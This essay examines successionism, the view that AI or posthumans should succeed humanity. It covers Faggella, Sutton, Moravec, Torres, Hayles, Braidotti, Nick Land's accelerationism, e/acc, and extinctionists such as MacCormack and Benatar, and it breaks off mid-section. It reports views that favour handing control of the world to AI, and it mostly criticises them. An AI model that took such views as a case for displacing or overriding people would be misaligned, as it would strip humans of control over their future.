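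Faggella asked the audience to picture consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, he suggested that people should let it. He said the alternative was to tie morality for ever to "23 chromosomes", and the audience applauded loudly.

Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that people should then "take it off the leash". He accepted that only a select group of humans would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans made it. He thought the human spirit would live on because companies had trained AI on human writing, and "on the cosmic level" he was fine with that.

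An invitation-only event can't show how common these opinions are in the industry, and Carson attended without sharing them. But the researcher's opinion matters more than most people's because his employer is building the technology.

### Becoming the successor or building it

The biologist wants some people to become humanity's successors, while the researcher would accept successors that had never been people. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, bases a classification on this difference. Transhumanists want our successors to be transformed humans. AI successionists would accept AIs built from scratch, which would displace people much as an invasive species takes over an island.

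Torres opposes both transhumanists and AI successionists, and calls them "pro-extinctionist". The complaint in the title is that journalists who write only about successionists miss the larger group. Altman, for example, doesn't appear to be a successionist, but he has said that people will have to merge with machines to survive. He also signed up with Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve his brain so that it could later be turned into software. Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that this carries risks.

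Transhumanists are still concerned with humans. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, which The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes, calls for "broadening human potential" by overcoming ageing, suffering, cognitive shortcomings and confinement to the Earth. None of these aims requires replacing anyone. The declaration also acknowledges serious risks.

Individual thinkers are harder to classify than doctrines. Sutton's conclusion covers both augmented humans and AI. Moravec welcomed robot descendants but found it disappointing to think of them upstaging him, so he wanted to become one. Musk wants humans to merge with AI and says he fears for humanity. Yet in October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader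 is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main program. Many readers took him to mean that humanity's job is to start AI and then give way to it, although a single post can be read in other ways.

Inconsistent labels make this worse. Samuel uses "posthumanists" for the guests who wanted descendants beyond humanity altogether, which is almost the opposite of what Braidotti or Herbrechter would mean by the word.

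Torres's distinction between the two camps also depends on whether an uploaded mind would still be the same person. In an earlier article for Tech Policy Press, Torres argues that it would not. Software can be copied, so there could be one copy of a woman in France and another in China. If the copy in France were destroyed, she would be both dead and alive. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thinks uploading oneself would be an expensive form of suicide. If he is right, a transhumanist who uploads herself to become a transformed human instead dies and leaves behind a newly built AI with her memories.

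### Whether humans could live alongside their successors

Torres divides the agenda into two steps. First, people create or become a new posthuman species. Second, that species replaces humanity. People who want both steps hold the "replacement view". Those who want the new species but also want ordinary humans to go on living hold the "coexistence view", which most transhumanists who discuss the matter in public would presumably choose.

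Torres thinks the coexistence view leads to the same outcome as the replacement view. Once posthumans ran the world, humans would be irrelevant to its economy, science and politics, but would still use land, energy and materials that posthumans thought they could put to better use. In Torres's view, humans wouldn't last long under these conditions. Some posthumans might even think it kinder to let humanity end. Torres quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep.

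The argument is strongest for the early years, when everybody is still on one planet. A data centre and a town may need water from the same river, and a town with no economic value to the people or machines in charge would be in a weak position. The argument gets weaker if posthumans spread into space, as most of these writers hope. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used the rest could leave the Earth alone and lose very little. It still might not do so, just as humans wiped out the dodo when they could have spared it.

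People also protect things they have no use for. They pay for hospices and tend the graves of strangers. Whether posthumans would do the same depends on what they valued and whether anyone could hold them to it, and Torres's argument doesn't settle either question. The argument is a good reason to doubt promises of coexistence that come with no means of enforcement, but it doesn't show that the people making them want humans to die out, since they may be mistaken about what would happen.

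The people Torres criticises have responded to parts of this criticism. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports that Amodei recently denied that he or Anthropic supports handing control to AI. Williams thinks Amodei's writings suggest otherwise, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit in supporting a handover. Williams also cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports one. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure support for extinction, because many who favour a handover expect humans to live well under a benevolent AI. But Amodei's denial doesn't answer Torres's argument either, because that argument is about what would happen after a handover, whatever Amodei wants.

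The writer Scott Alexander offers a more substantive defence, though he was addressing the psychologist Steven Pinker, not Torres. He wants scientists to have the time and resources to make superhuman AI safe. In a passage that Torres quotes, he says that banning it for ever would leave civilisation in "permanent" childhood or send it to an early grave. On this view, refusing the posthuman future would also do harm, because people would go on dying of diseases that a safe AI could have cured. Torres replies that almost none of the 8.3 billion people alive want AI to run the world. That is probably close to the truth, but many of them would still like AI to cure diseases such as cancer.

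### The old ladder with a new top rung

Critical posthumanists object instead that both of Torres's camps have demoted human beings but kept the humanist way of ranking beings. N. Katherine Hayles made an early version of this argument against Moravec in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), beginning with his account of a brain operation.

Moravec describes mind uploading as something that happens to "you". A robot surgeon opens your skull while you are awake and scans the top few millimetres of your brain. It writes a program that imitates this layer, and you press a button to switch between the program and the tissue until you are satisfied that they feel the same. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process on each layer below until your skull is empty. Your old body goes into spasms and dies, and you open your eyes in a new body whose style, colour and material you chose.

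Hayles calls this cranial liposuction, and asks how anyone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that it would leave a mind unchanged. She traces the belief to the history of information theory. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined information by how improbable a message is among all the messages that someone could have sent. The definition leaves out what the message means and what carries it, which makes it very useful for designing telephone lines. The British physicist Donald MacKay wanted a definition that included the change a message makes in the person who receives it, but that change was much harder to measure, so researchers adopted Shannon's instead. Researchers in cybernetics then began to describe people and animals as processors of information in something like Shannon's sense. After that it seemed natural to think of a mind as a pattern that a computer could hold as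 well as a brain.

Hayles replies that information always exists in some physical form, and that the form matters. Moravec would accept the first point, because his uploaded minds always run on a machine. But in *Mind Children* he defines a person as the pattern and process going on in head and body, and calls everything else "mere jelly". So they disagree about whether the same mind could survive a change of body.

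Moravec's own article supports her on this point. Soon after the operation, the patient thinks a thousand times faster and has reprogrammed himself to feel less boredom. He swaps memories with other minds until most of what he remembers happened to somebody else. Moravec admits that life, death and identity will "lose their present meaning". If so, it is hard to say in what sense the patient has survived.

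Hayles also connects the operation to humanism. In liberal political theory, the individual owned his body much as he owned his house, and thought of his real self as the mind that owned them both. Moravec's patient takes this idea to its limit by trading in his body for a new one. Hayles concludes that Moravec keeps the autonomous individual and merely promises him immortality. Her conclusion fits the patient who picks a colour for his new body, but it fits the end of the article less well, because by then the individual has almost disappeared.

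Hayles's argument matters most for transhumanists who hope to upload themselves. It has less force against people who want to build an AI from scratch, because that doesn't require anyone to survive being uploaded. Hayles now counts AI as a cogniser, so she can't object that a machine without a living body is unable to think.

Braidotti makes a broader charge in her essay for the Berggruen Institute, where she calls transhumanists "post-anthropocentric and neo-humanist at the same time". They are post-anthropocentric because they think computers have advantages over the human brain. They are neo-humanist in their values, because they want to complete the Enlightenment's project of perfecting humanity through reason. Braidotti treats this as a contradiction, but strictly it isn't one. A person can prize reason above everything and then discover that something else reasons better. The combination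 does explain how a writer can sound like a critic of human arrogance while judging minds by a standard that humans devised to praise themselves.

The Transhumanist Declaration, which refers to unrealised human potential, fits her description well. Sutton only partly fits it. He tells Patel that humans are animals first, that language is "a small veneer on the surface", and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. By intelligence he means the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which squirrels also have. This view of humans is unlike that of Renaissance humanism. His four stages are closer to humanism, because they describe the universe as progressing towards beings that design things.

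The design researcher Jelle van Dijk thinks the problem is in the technology as well as in what people say about it. In *Post-human Interaction Design, Yes, but Cautiously* (2020), he argues that AI carries a Cartesian and humanist logic. Descartes saw the mind as a thinking thing, separate from the body and the world, that knows the world through ideas. Much of AI is structured the same way, in that a system takes in data, builds a representation, computes an answer and outputs it. Van Dijk warns that designers who welcome "smart" objects as partners, hoping to escape the human-centred view, may be filling people's homes with devices built on Descartes's model of the mind.

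This is a good description of older AI and a fair warning about smart speakers. It's less convincing as an explanation of successionism, because Moravec and Sutton both disliked the older kind of AI. Moravec complained that the reasoning programs of the 1980s had no common sense, and thought progress would come from robots that had to see and move in the real world. Sutton says that large language models only mimic people, and that real intelligence learns from acting and seeing what happens. Both think a mind needs a body to learn with, but they don't think it matters which body it has.

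### Is Faggella's measure a human one?

If the posthumanist charge is correct, the criteria that rank AI highest actually measure how closely a being resembles an idealised human. One way to check is to see how they rank everything else.

Moravec's scale doesn't put humans at the top. He says that elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid have brains up to twenty times the size of ours. (The sperm whale's, the heaviest, is about six times as heavy.) If the size of the hardware decided who should inherit the Earth, whales would have had a claim to it long before computers did. Moravec instead proposes to copy the whales' minds and weave them into "our cultural tapestry", and to store the information in simpler organisms in data banks. Whales would contribute to a future that belongs to another culture. So although his scale isn't modelled on humans, he sets it aside when it favours whales.

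Faggella ranks minds by two measures, consciousness and potentia. Bats, octopuses and very probably fish are conscious too, so if consciousness is the flame, it is odd to describe humanity as the torch. The description makes sense only if human consciousness is the kind that really counts. Faggella also promises bliss beyond human imagination, but if nobody can imagine it, nobody can say how much of it would make up for the loss of everyone alive.

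Potentia looks like an even less human standard, but Faggella appears to weight it by human preferences. In Spinoza's sense, everything has some potentia, including a stone. If it means the power to keep going, bacteria have done better than any other form of life. They have lasted for more than three billion years and will probably outlive us. Faggella isn't looking for a successor like bacteria, so he must be giving extra weight to certain powers, such as understanding, planning and expanding into new places, which people in his line of work admire.

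Braidotti uses the same word. In *The Posthuman* she contrasts power that restricts people, *potestas*, with power that enables them, *potentia*, and she wants more of the latter. She thinks it grows through relations with others, so wiping out most of those others would be unlikely to increase it. Spinoza's own views don't settle the matter. He held that each thing strives to persist in its own being, which gives humans no reason to step aside for something stronger. But he also held that a being's right extends as far as its power. He inferred that people may use animals as they please, and by the same reasoning a sufficiently powerful AI would have that right over people.

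Even if the weights are human, the charge doesn't defeat the ranking, since Hayward argues that every usable measure of value will have something human in it. The problem for successionists is more specific, because Faggella asks people to look past their own species and take the cosmic view, yet the qualities he ranks highly from that view are the ones ambitious humans admire.

### Valuing minds without copying the human

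Successionists can reasonably reply that valuing sentience, the capacity to feel, doesn't require modelling it on humans. Animal campaigners have valued it this way for two centuries, and a machine that could suffer would have the same sort of moral claim as a hen. Anyone who calls this position humanism in disguise would have to say the same about the case against battery cages.

I think this answer succeeds, but it gives the successionist less than he wants. Sentience explains why a being counts, but ranking sentient beings also requires a way to measure how much they feel, and there is no agreed test for whether an AI feels anything. Sentience also makes many other creatures count. Insects outnumber people by roughly a billion to one, and some biologists think that at least a few of them feel pain. A supercivilisation that kept whales as scans and beetles as DNA records would have to show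 that its own feelings were worth more than all of theirs.

A successionist could instead value creative capacity, and say that the best successor is the one that creates the most new things. This needn't be a human-centred measure either, since evolution has no mind and has produced the peacock, the tapeworm and several hundred thousand kinds of beetle. But a living planet would also rank high by that standard, and clearing it to make room for AI designers might reduce the amount of novelty in the world.

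The other successionist reply, which is harder for posthumanists to answer, is that people who refuse to rank anything have no basis for choosing between futures. Suppose one future contains AIs that feel nothing and cover the planet with warehouses, and another contains humans, animals and contented artificial minds. Almost everyone prefers the second, but a person who refuses all comparison can't explain that preference or object to the warehouses.

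Posthumanists can answer that ranking futures is different from ranking beings, which is what they object to. A city council that chooses to build a hospital instead of a stadium has judged one plan better than the other, without deciding that patients matter more than football fans. Braidotti similarly prefers relations that increase what people and other creatures can do, so she can condemn the warehouses for destroying nearly all such relations.

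This works when the same citizens will exist under both plans, but less well when the plans determine who will exist. A company designing an artificial mind has to choose whether the mind can suffer or get bored, and whether it will care about anything outside itself. Its engineers can't consult the mind beforehand, and they can't avoid the choice by declaring all minds equal. They need some view of what makes a life go well, including a nonhuman life. Critical posthumanists have so far written much more about who gets to make such choices than about which choices would be right.

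## Accelerationism: shared sources, opposite conclusion

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks nobody is in a position to decide who designs humanity's successors. If he is right, there is no point in arguing over who should. In his view, capitalism is turning itself into an artificial intelligence, it needs people only until it can run without them, and no government or movement can stop it. Sutton also calls succession inevitable, but he expects researchers to bring it about, whereas Land attributes it mainly to the economy.

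Land started from several of the same books as the critical posthumanists but came to expect, and more or less welcome, the end of humanity. This makes him a better test than Page or Faggella of whether posthumanist ideas lead to replacement.

The label "accelerationism" is confusing because different groups use it for different things. Cunningham, in *A Marxist Heresy*, describes left-wing writers adopting the term, which the theorist Benjamin Noys had meant as a criticism. Far-right terrorists also use it, for violence intended to make society collapse. The philosopher Vincent Lê notes in *The no-human future* (2026) that the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used the word in his manifesto. These terrorists want a white state and have little interest in machines taking over.

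### What Land and the posthumanists both read

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), he gave a talk there called "Meltdown" in the spring of 1994, to an audience that had mostly been at a rave the night before. A year later he and the cyberfeminist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed philosophy with fiction, electronic music and the occult. He resigned in the late 1990s after a kind of breakdown, moved to Shanghai, and later became a leading figure on the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right.

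His most important source was *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Braidotti's philosophy is in large part a feminist reading of Deleuze. Deleuze and Guattari describe capitalism as a force that breaks people and things loose from their fixed places, a process they call deterritorialisation. For example, when English landlords enclosed common land, many peasants lost their place in a village and became workers who could sell their labour anywhere.

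In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land explains the idea through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room at the same temperature, correcting every change. In positive feedback, each change causes more of the same, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land equates positive feedback with deterritorialisation, which he says is the only thing accelerationists have ever really talked about.

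He also claims that Deleuze and Guattari recommended speeding the process up, but they are more hesitant in the passage he quotes. They ask which path a revolutionary should take and whether there is one at all. They consider withdrawing from the world market, then wonder whether it might be better to go further and "accelerate the process", because "perhaps" restraints have not loosened enough. They also thought that capitalism keeps restoring restraints, and in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) they warned readers against removing them all at once. Braidotti is much more sympathetic to this caution than Land, who had little patience with it.

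Haraway and Land also both draw on Lynn Margulis. Haraway sees the merger that produced mitochondria as an example of living things making each other. In *Meltdown*, Land describes the same bacteria as refugees from the catastrophic build-up of oxygen in the atmosphere, and the cell nucleus as a command centre that has held them down ever since. He sides with the bacteria. The shared biology therefore can't explain why Haraway wants more cooperation and Land wants escape.

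Land also shares part of critical posthumanism's motive. Lê thinks Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. Around 1988 Land expected a revolt against capitalism to be the best way to do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism itself would do it better, because it would eventually produce an intelligence that made human intelligence look small. But even if such an intelligence showed that humans matter less than they thought, that would not be a reason for them to die.

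### From markets to extinction

"Meltdown" is closer to a prose poem than to a philosophy paper, and Land does not number his premises. Put together with his other essays, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Capitalism is a positive feedback loop in which trade and industry make each other grow.
2. The loop processes information and improves itself, so it is a kind of intelligence.
3. It depends on people only because nothing better is available yet.
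4. Competition will replace people with machines at everything they do.
5. Nobody can stop this, and objections to it on behalf of human values are useless.
6. Therefore humanity will not survive.

It is partly true that markets process information. If a flood closes a copper mine, the price of copper rises, and factories all over the world use less of it without needing to hear about the flood. But Land goes much further in "Machinic Desire", an essay collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). He says that what looks to people like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources.

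Taken literally, this would mean that causes can come after their effects. A more charitable reading is that every company that cuts its wage bill brings a fully automated economy closer, as though it were working towards one. This is plausible, but a process can lead to an outcome without aiming at it, as a river reaches the sea. A system can also pass on information and grow without having any aim, and if capital has no aims of its own, it isn't really invading anything.

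Land's claim about people is easier to test. In "Meltdown" he calls man "a problem, drag" that capital has to overcome. Companies count human work as a cost and buy machines to reduce it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* lists people's remaining roles in such an economy as workers, nominal owners and consumers. Any of these roles could shrink. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960 because tractors and lorries took over their work.

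Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can vote and own shares in the companies that might replace them. Land answers that ownership by scattered, anonymous shareholders has become as empty as democratic sovereignty. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand companies does have little control over them, but her weak position depends on company law and pension rules, which legislatures have changed before.

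Palladium also describes a start-up founder who claimed to be defending human interests against the machine. He had put algorithms in important decision-making roles because, he said, people are corruptible and procedures are transparent. The story supports Land's view that people remove themselves from decisions for ordinary, respectable reasons, but it also shows that the founder chose to do this himself and was not forced to by an alien intelligence.

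Land takes a precedent from Moravec, who had borrowed the idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were crystals in clay. Carbon-based molecules at first helped the crystals do this, then gradually took over the copying and no longer needed the clay. Moravec thought machines were now taking over from life in the same way. The theory is speculative, and few researchers on the origin of life favour it. Even if it is right, clay has no interests that could be harmed, so we can't infer from its replacement whether a takeover would be acceptable to people.

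The remaining claim is that nobody can stop the process. In "Circuitries", Land writes that if we think we can, "we are even more stupid than we seem". In his later introduction, he argues that this is because change is speeding up while institutions need as much time as ever to make decisions, so by the time they see a problem, it is too late to act. He compares this to a brake failure.

This is a serious worry about AI, but it doesn't show that action is futile. When the usual means of control fail, people can still look for others. Governments have also stopped profitable technologies before. In 1987, for example, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to stop, because it promises more money and military power and because substitutes for those chemicals were within reach. The precedent shows only that competition doesn't always prevent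 governments from stopping a profitable technology.

Land's one attempt at a timetable failed. "Meltdown" lists dates on the way to the final collapse: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to one, and if the halving continues, the series ends in 2012. The dates fit this pattern so exactly that Land probably chose them for it. AI has improved enough since 1994 to make his general direction look less fanciful, but he forecast that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," and the period he had in mind has passed.

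### Where the paths divide

Land would agree with Braidotti that the global economy no longer puts humans first, but he takes the side of the market.

Braidotti and Land disagree about whether change has a single direction. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti discusses becoming-animal, becoming-earth and becoming-machine, and a person or a society can move in any of these ways. Land considers only becoming-machine. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* objects that his prophecy of extinction gives history a fixed goal that justifies everything leading up to it, and calls this "far too optimistic". Land could answer that capital has no goal except its own growth, but then he needs to explain why that growth must end in superhuman intelligence when it might instead stall, collapse or stabilize.

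They also disagree about who acts. Critical posthumanists usually attribute action to many things together, as Bennett does with the blackout of 2003. Land argues that one of these things, capital, directs the rest. In this respect he is less of a posthumanist than he seems, because he still puts a sovereign at the centre of history, with capital in the place of Man.

In Land's account, bodies and the living world do little to slow capital down. He describes the biosphere dissolving into the technosphere, the worldwide mass of machines and infrastructure. Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* criticises people who treat technology as if it moved by itself, without consuming energy, and cites the theorist McKenzie Wark's point that the forces of production "are also energy systems". A feedback loop made of chips and power stations needs fuel, water and land, so physical limits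 could slow capital down, although they might do so only after it had wrecked a great deal.

Braidotti and Land disagree most sharply over refusal. Braidotti wants communities to be able to turn down enhancement altogether. Land treats a refusal as friction, and he mockingly calls everything people do to protect themselves from the process, including governments, families and fixed identities, the Human Security System. Nothing he took from Deleuze and Guattari requires this view, since someone can believe that identities are fluid and still think it matters whether a woman agrees to what happens to her.

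### Accelerationists with other plans for humanity

Several other accelerationists reject Land's conclusion, including some who learned from him.

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published on the website Critical Legal Thinking in 2013, is the founding text of left accelerationism. Williams and Srnicek want to keep the technology that capitalism has produced and use it for other purposes. They think that automation, if companies did not control it, could make possible something like the three-hour workday that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. One of their models is Cybersyn, a computer network that Chile's socialist government built in the early 1970s to help it plan the economy, though they admit that it ultimately failed.

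In "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argue that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism moves fast but only in directions that are profitable, so it produces slightly better gadgets when it might have produced more free time. They insist that technology is never enough without political action.

Human survival is one of their main reasons for writing, and they clearly do not welcome extinction. They name climate breakdown as the most serious danger because it threatens the continued existence of the present human population. They also hope that humans will expand beyond the Earth and "our immediate bodily forms", a transhumanist hope, and they want "maximal mastery" over society and its environment, an aim Braidotti would hardly accept. They also think secrecy and exclusion have a place in politics, which is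 hard to reconcile with her demand for participation.

Land dismisses the project because he thinks the line between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial. Anything that can keep social change accelerating, he says, will necessarily be capital. This makes his position very hard to refute, but only because it is true by definition. If a socialist government automated its factories and shared out the free time, he would have to say either that it wasn't really accelerating or that it was really capitalist, and neither answer would matter to the people with the free time.

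The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani has acknowledged a debt to Land, as O'Sullivan notes in *Accelerationism Prometheanism Mythotechnesis*. He calls his own position inhumanism, and by "the inhuman" he means people's ability to revise what they are and what they believe. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he says this is "certainly not a license for antihuman liquidation". He returns to Foucault's face drawn in sand, and wants the wave to erase it so that people can draw a better one.

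Negarestani's main charge against Land is that he turns a prediction into a justification. Land treats whatever wins the competition as having deserved to win, and treats every objection as a symptom of panic, so he never has to answer one. Negarestani replies that a claim is rational only if other people can criticise it and force its author to correct it. Dismissing objections as panic ends the argument without refuting them.

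Negarestani's position on the future of the human species is less clear. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he holds that rational agency depends on being able to give and ask for reasons with others, not on biology. An AI could therefore qualify, and reason could outlast our species. He doesn't justify destroying people who can take part in this exchange, but he doesn't promise that biological humans will always exist. Critical posthumanists would also object to making reason so central, because a baby or a dog can't exchange reasons but can still be wronged.

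Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the most influential version in Silicon Valley. Two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", coined the name in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation, and expect this to solve problems such as poverty and climate change. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen took almost exactly the opposite view to Land's, writing that the "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is" because it works for us.

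Palladium distinguishes two camps behind the slogan. Naive optimists argue that technology has always been good for people, so AI will be too. "Honest extinctionists" reply that people benefited from earlier technology because they were the only intelligent beings, and that AI will end this monopoly. They accept this outcome and still want to speed up AI development. The extinctionists explain the past better, since steam engines needed people to run them and a sufficiently capable AI might not. But they give no reason for wanting the outcome they predict.

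The movement's success also counts against the idea that acceleration happens by itself. Lê describes how technology figures close to e/acc backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election with donations and memes. In office, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure by 2029. If nobody could affect the speed of AI development, paying for an election campaign would have had little point. The donors could have kept their money and voters could have chosen differently, so it isn't enough to reply, as a follower of Land might, that capital was acting through the donors.

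### Whether criticism can change anything

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops according to its own logic and that society has to adapt. Herbrechter thinks people should resist this belief, and he particularly dislikes the idea of technology as an independent sphere alongside the biosphere. He accepts that technology can't be trusted to deliver what scientists, companies or politicians want from it, but he says it doesn't follow that nobody can control or at least deflect it.

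Accelerationists reply to critical theorists that their criticism changes nothing, even if it is correct. Land calls capital "saturated by critique" because advertisers use communist imagery and denunciations of the media sell more media. In a later essay, "Critique of Transcendental Miserablism", he mocks left-wing writers who have given up on building a better economy and merely hate the present one. He sums up their reasoning as a syllogism: time is on the side of capitalism, capitalism makes me sad, so time must be evil.

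Herbrechter concedes much of this. He thinks the theorists who attacked fixed categories in the 1980s and 1990s did liberate people, but companies were discovering at the same time that hybrid identities meant new markets. The theorists' work lost its political force while the gap between rich and poor grew. Posthumanist philosophers came late to a development that cybernetics had started, and often did not notice that they were helping technological capitalism by continuing to "give it ideas".

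He goes further and says that the interests behind these technologies already follow "a posthumanist if not even a posthuman logic", which is close to Land's own view. He also admits that the replacement of people by machines seems more and more inevitable. But he traces it to an old and very human desire to become more than human, which people can reconsider, rather than to a drive in capital itself.

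Herbrechter's concession is also a problem for Land. If theorists have supplied companies with useful ideas, then theory affects what happens, and Land can't also say that it makes no difference. He can say that the effects are lopsided, which is probably true. Criticism that depends on the goodwill of the people it criticises usually changes little. A company can use an essay on blurred boundaries to advertise a chatbot and ignore the pages on exploitation.

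It has a better chance when someone with power over those people takes it up. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs. Manufacturers kept using asbestos for decades, and Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. Land could fairly point out that nobody has a century to wait with AI. But the ban depended on people describing the harm, and it would have come sooner if more of them had believed they could do something about it.

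Predictions of inevitability can discourage this belief. Palladium, which accepts much of Land's diagnosis, accuses accelerationists of playing a "double game" in which they call the outcome inevitable to demoralise their opponents, then tell them that all they can do is embrace it. Similarly, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money, even when the bank could otherwise have survived.

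## Posthumanist and antihumanist thinkers who accept the end of the human

Critical posthumanists can disown Land fairly easily, because he sides with the market against most of what they want to protect. They have a harder time disowning Patricia MacCormack, Claire Colebrook and David Roden. All three philosophers work on posthumanist questions, often with the same French sources as Braidotti, and take the end of humanity seriously. MacCormack recommends it, so some posthumanist thought does support human disappearance.

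Thinkers who accept the end of the human do not necessarily help the successionist. They may welcome human disappearance, permit it, or only think through what it would mean. Even those who welcome it may have reasons that an AI successor would not satisfy, just as someone who wants an old factory replaced by a meadow would not want a bigger factory there.

### MacCormack's call to stop having children

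MacCormack is a professor of continental philosophy at Anglia Ruskin University. In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), quoted in The New York Review of Books, she wants the human to end both as an idea that makes people exceptional and "actually as a species". Foucault expected a figure in European thought to vanish. MacCormack wants that too, but she also wants there to be no more people.

Her reason is the harm people do to other living things. The university's announcement, *Manifesto sets out radical solution to the ecological crisis facing the Earth* (2020), describes human extinction as her solution to that crisis. Her simplest instructions are "go vegan, don't breed".

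In extracts from her introduction, she advocates the "cessation of reproduction" and asks for care while the people already alive live out their lives. The website Stand Firm, which prints the extracts to ridicule them, calls the proposal universal genocide, but they don't support that description. The rule against killing people without their consent therefore doesn't count against her plan, though it would count against a successionist who was willing to let AI wipe people out.

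In her article *Embracing Death, Opening the World* (2020), MacCormack complains that people malign extinctionists as death cults when their concern is care. She also defends efilists, who think it would be better if no creature that can suffer existed ("efil" is "life" backwards). Efilists are awkward allies for her because they would object to a wilderness full of parasites and starving fawns, while she wants the death of the human to bring about "the liberation of all life" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*).

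The reviewer objects that if MacCormack values life for being strange, she should also value people, who are as strange as anything else. MacCormack can answer that humans stop everything else from living freely. But that is a reason for people to live differently, and perhaps for there to be far fewer of them. To justify human extinction, she has to show that even a small, vegan population would go on dominating the rest of life, which is much harder.

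Voluntary extinction also has the practical problem that it works only if nearly everyone agrees. The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "May we live long and die out", but if 99% of people stopped having children, the remaining 1% would still number 80 million. If their numbers doubled every 30 years, there would be 8 billion people again in about two centuries. MacCormack notes that a universal end to reproduction would not be eugenics, because it wouldn't select some people over others. This addresses Braidotti's worry about who gets chosen, but not her demand that people be able to refuse.

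MacCormack's reasons do not favour an AI successor. In the introduction she challenges what she calls "cyber biotechnic-based posthumanism" for treating evolution as a line running in one direction. She pictures a parabola instead, with the human at the top, nonhuman animals down one side, and down the other something that refuses human privilege and human systems of meaning. She also doesn't want a new posthumanism that would continue the old tendencies in a mutated form. A language model seems a very poor candidate for the other side of her parabola, because it consists of human systems of meaning to an unusual degree and the companies that build it expect it to extend human power over the planet.

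### Would other species be better off with machines?

A successionist could use only MacCormack's ecological argument and set aside what she says about meaning. Dietrich, for example, thinks that replacing humans would benefit other species, though that depends on what the machines need.

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that, but its share is growing quickly. The hardware also needs copper, silicon and many rarer materials, and mining them destroys habitats, as it would even if machines did the mining.

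The successionist can fairly reply that machines don't eat. Farming takes up almost half of the world's habitable land and is a leading cause of the loss of wild species. If all farms returned to forest and grassland, and machines stayed about as numerous as they are today, most wild animals would probably be better off than they are now. But they would be better off still with neither people nor machines, so someone who wants humans to go for the sake of other life has no reason to replace them.

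Successionists also want the machines to multiply and form a civilisation far greater than ours. Some transhumanists speak of turning all the matter and energy within reach into "computronium", a half-joking word for any material that can compute. Even at an ordinary growth rate of 2.3% a year, an AI civilisation that began with humanity's present energy use of about 20 terawatts would need ten times as much every century. In less than 400 years it would use as much energy as all the sunlight the Earth's surface absorbs, and the waste heat alone would kill most living things.

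The machines could avoid this by moving into space. But if they can live elsewhere, their arrival gives people no reason to leave the Earth. And if people are ruining the Earth, they were already doing so before anyone built the machines.

The most attractive version of the idea is an AI that would look after the natural world once people were gone, clearing up plastic and protecting the last rhinos. MacCormack would probably reject it, since she wants other creatures left to live on their own terms, and the AI would be deciding which species to protect and which to remove. Less strict ecologists might welcome such an AI, but it could do the same work while people were still around, and people would be needed to notice if it began harming the animals it was meant to protect.

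### Extinction to prevent suffering

Some people want humanity to end for reasons largely unrelated to the environment. *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) defines antinatalism as assigning a negative value to reproduction. Antinatalists may worry about the environment, but they may also think that children's lives will be bad, or that parents wrong a child by creating it without its permission.

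The philosopher David Benatar gives the best-known argument against having children in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses out. A child who is never born avoids every pain and misses nothing, so he argues that bringing a child into the world always harms it. Benatar welcomes the idea that there will one day be no people.

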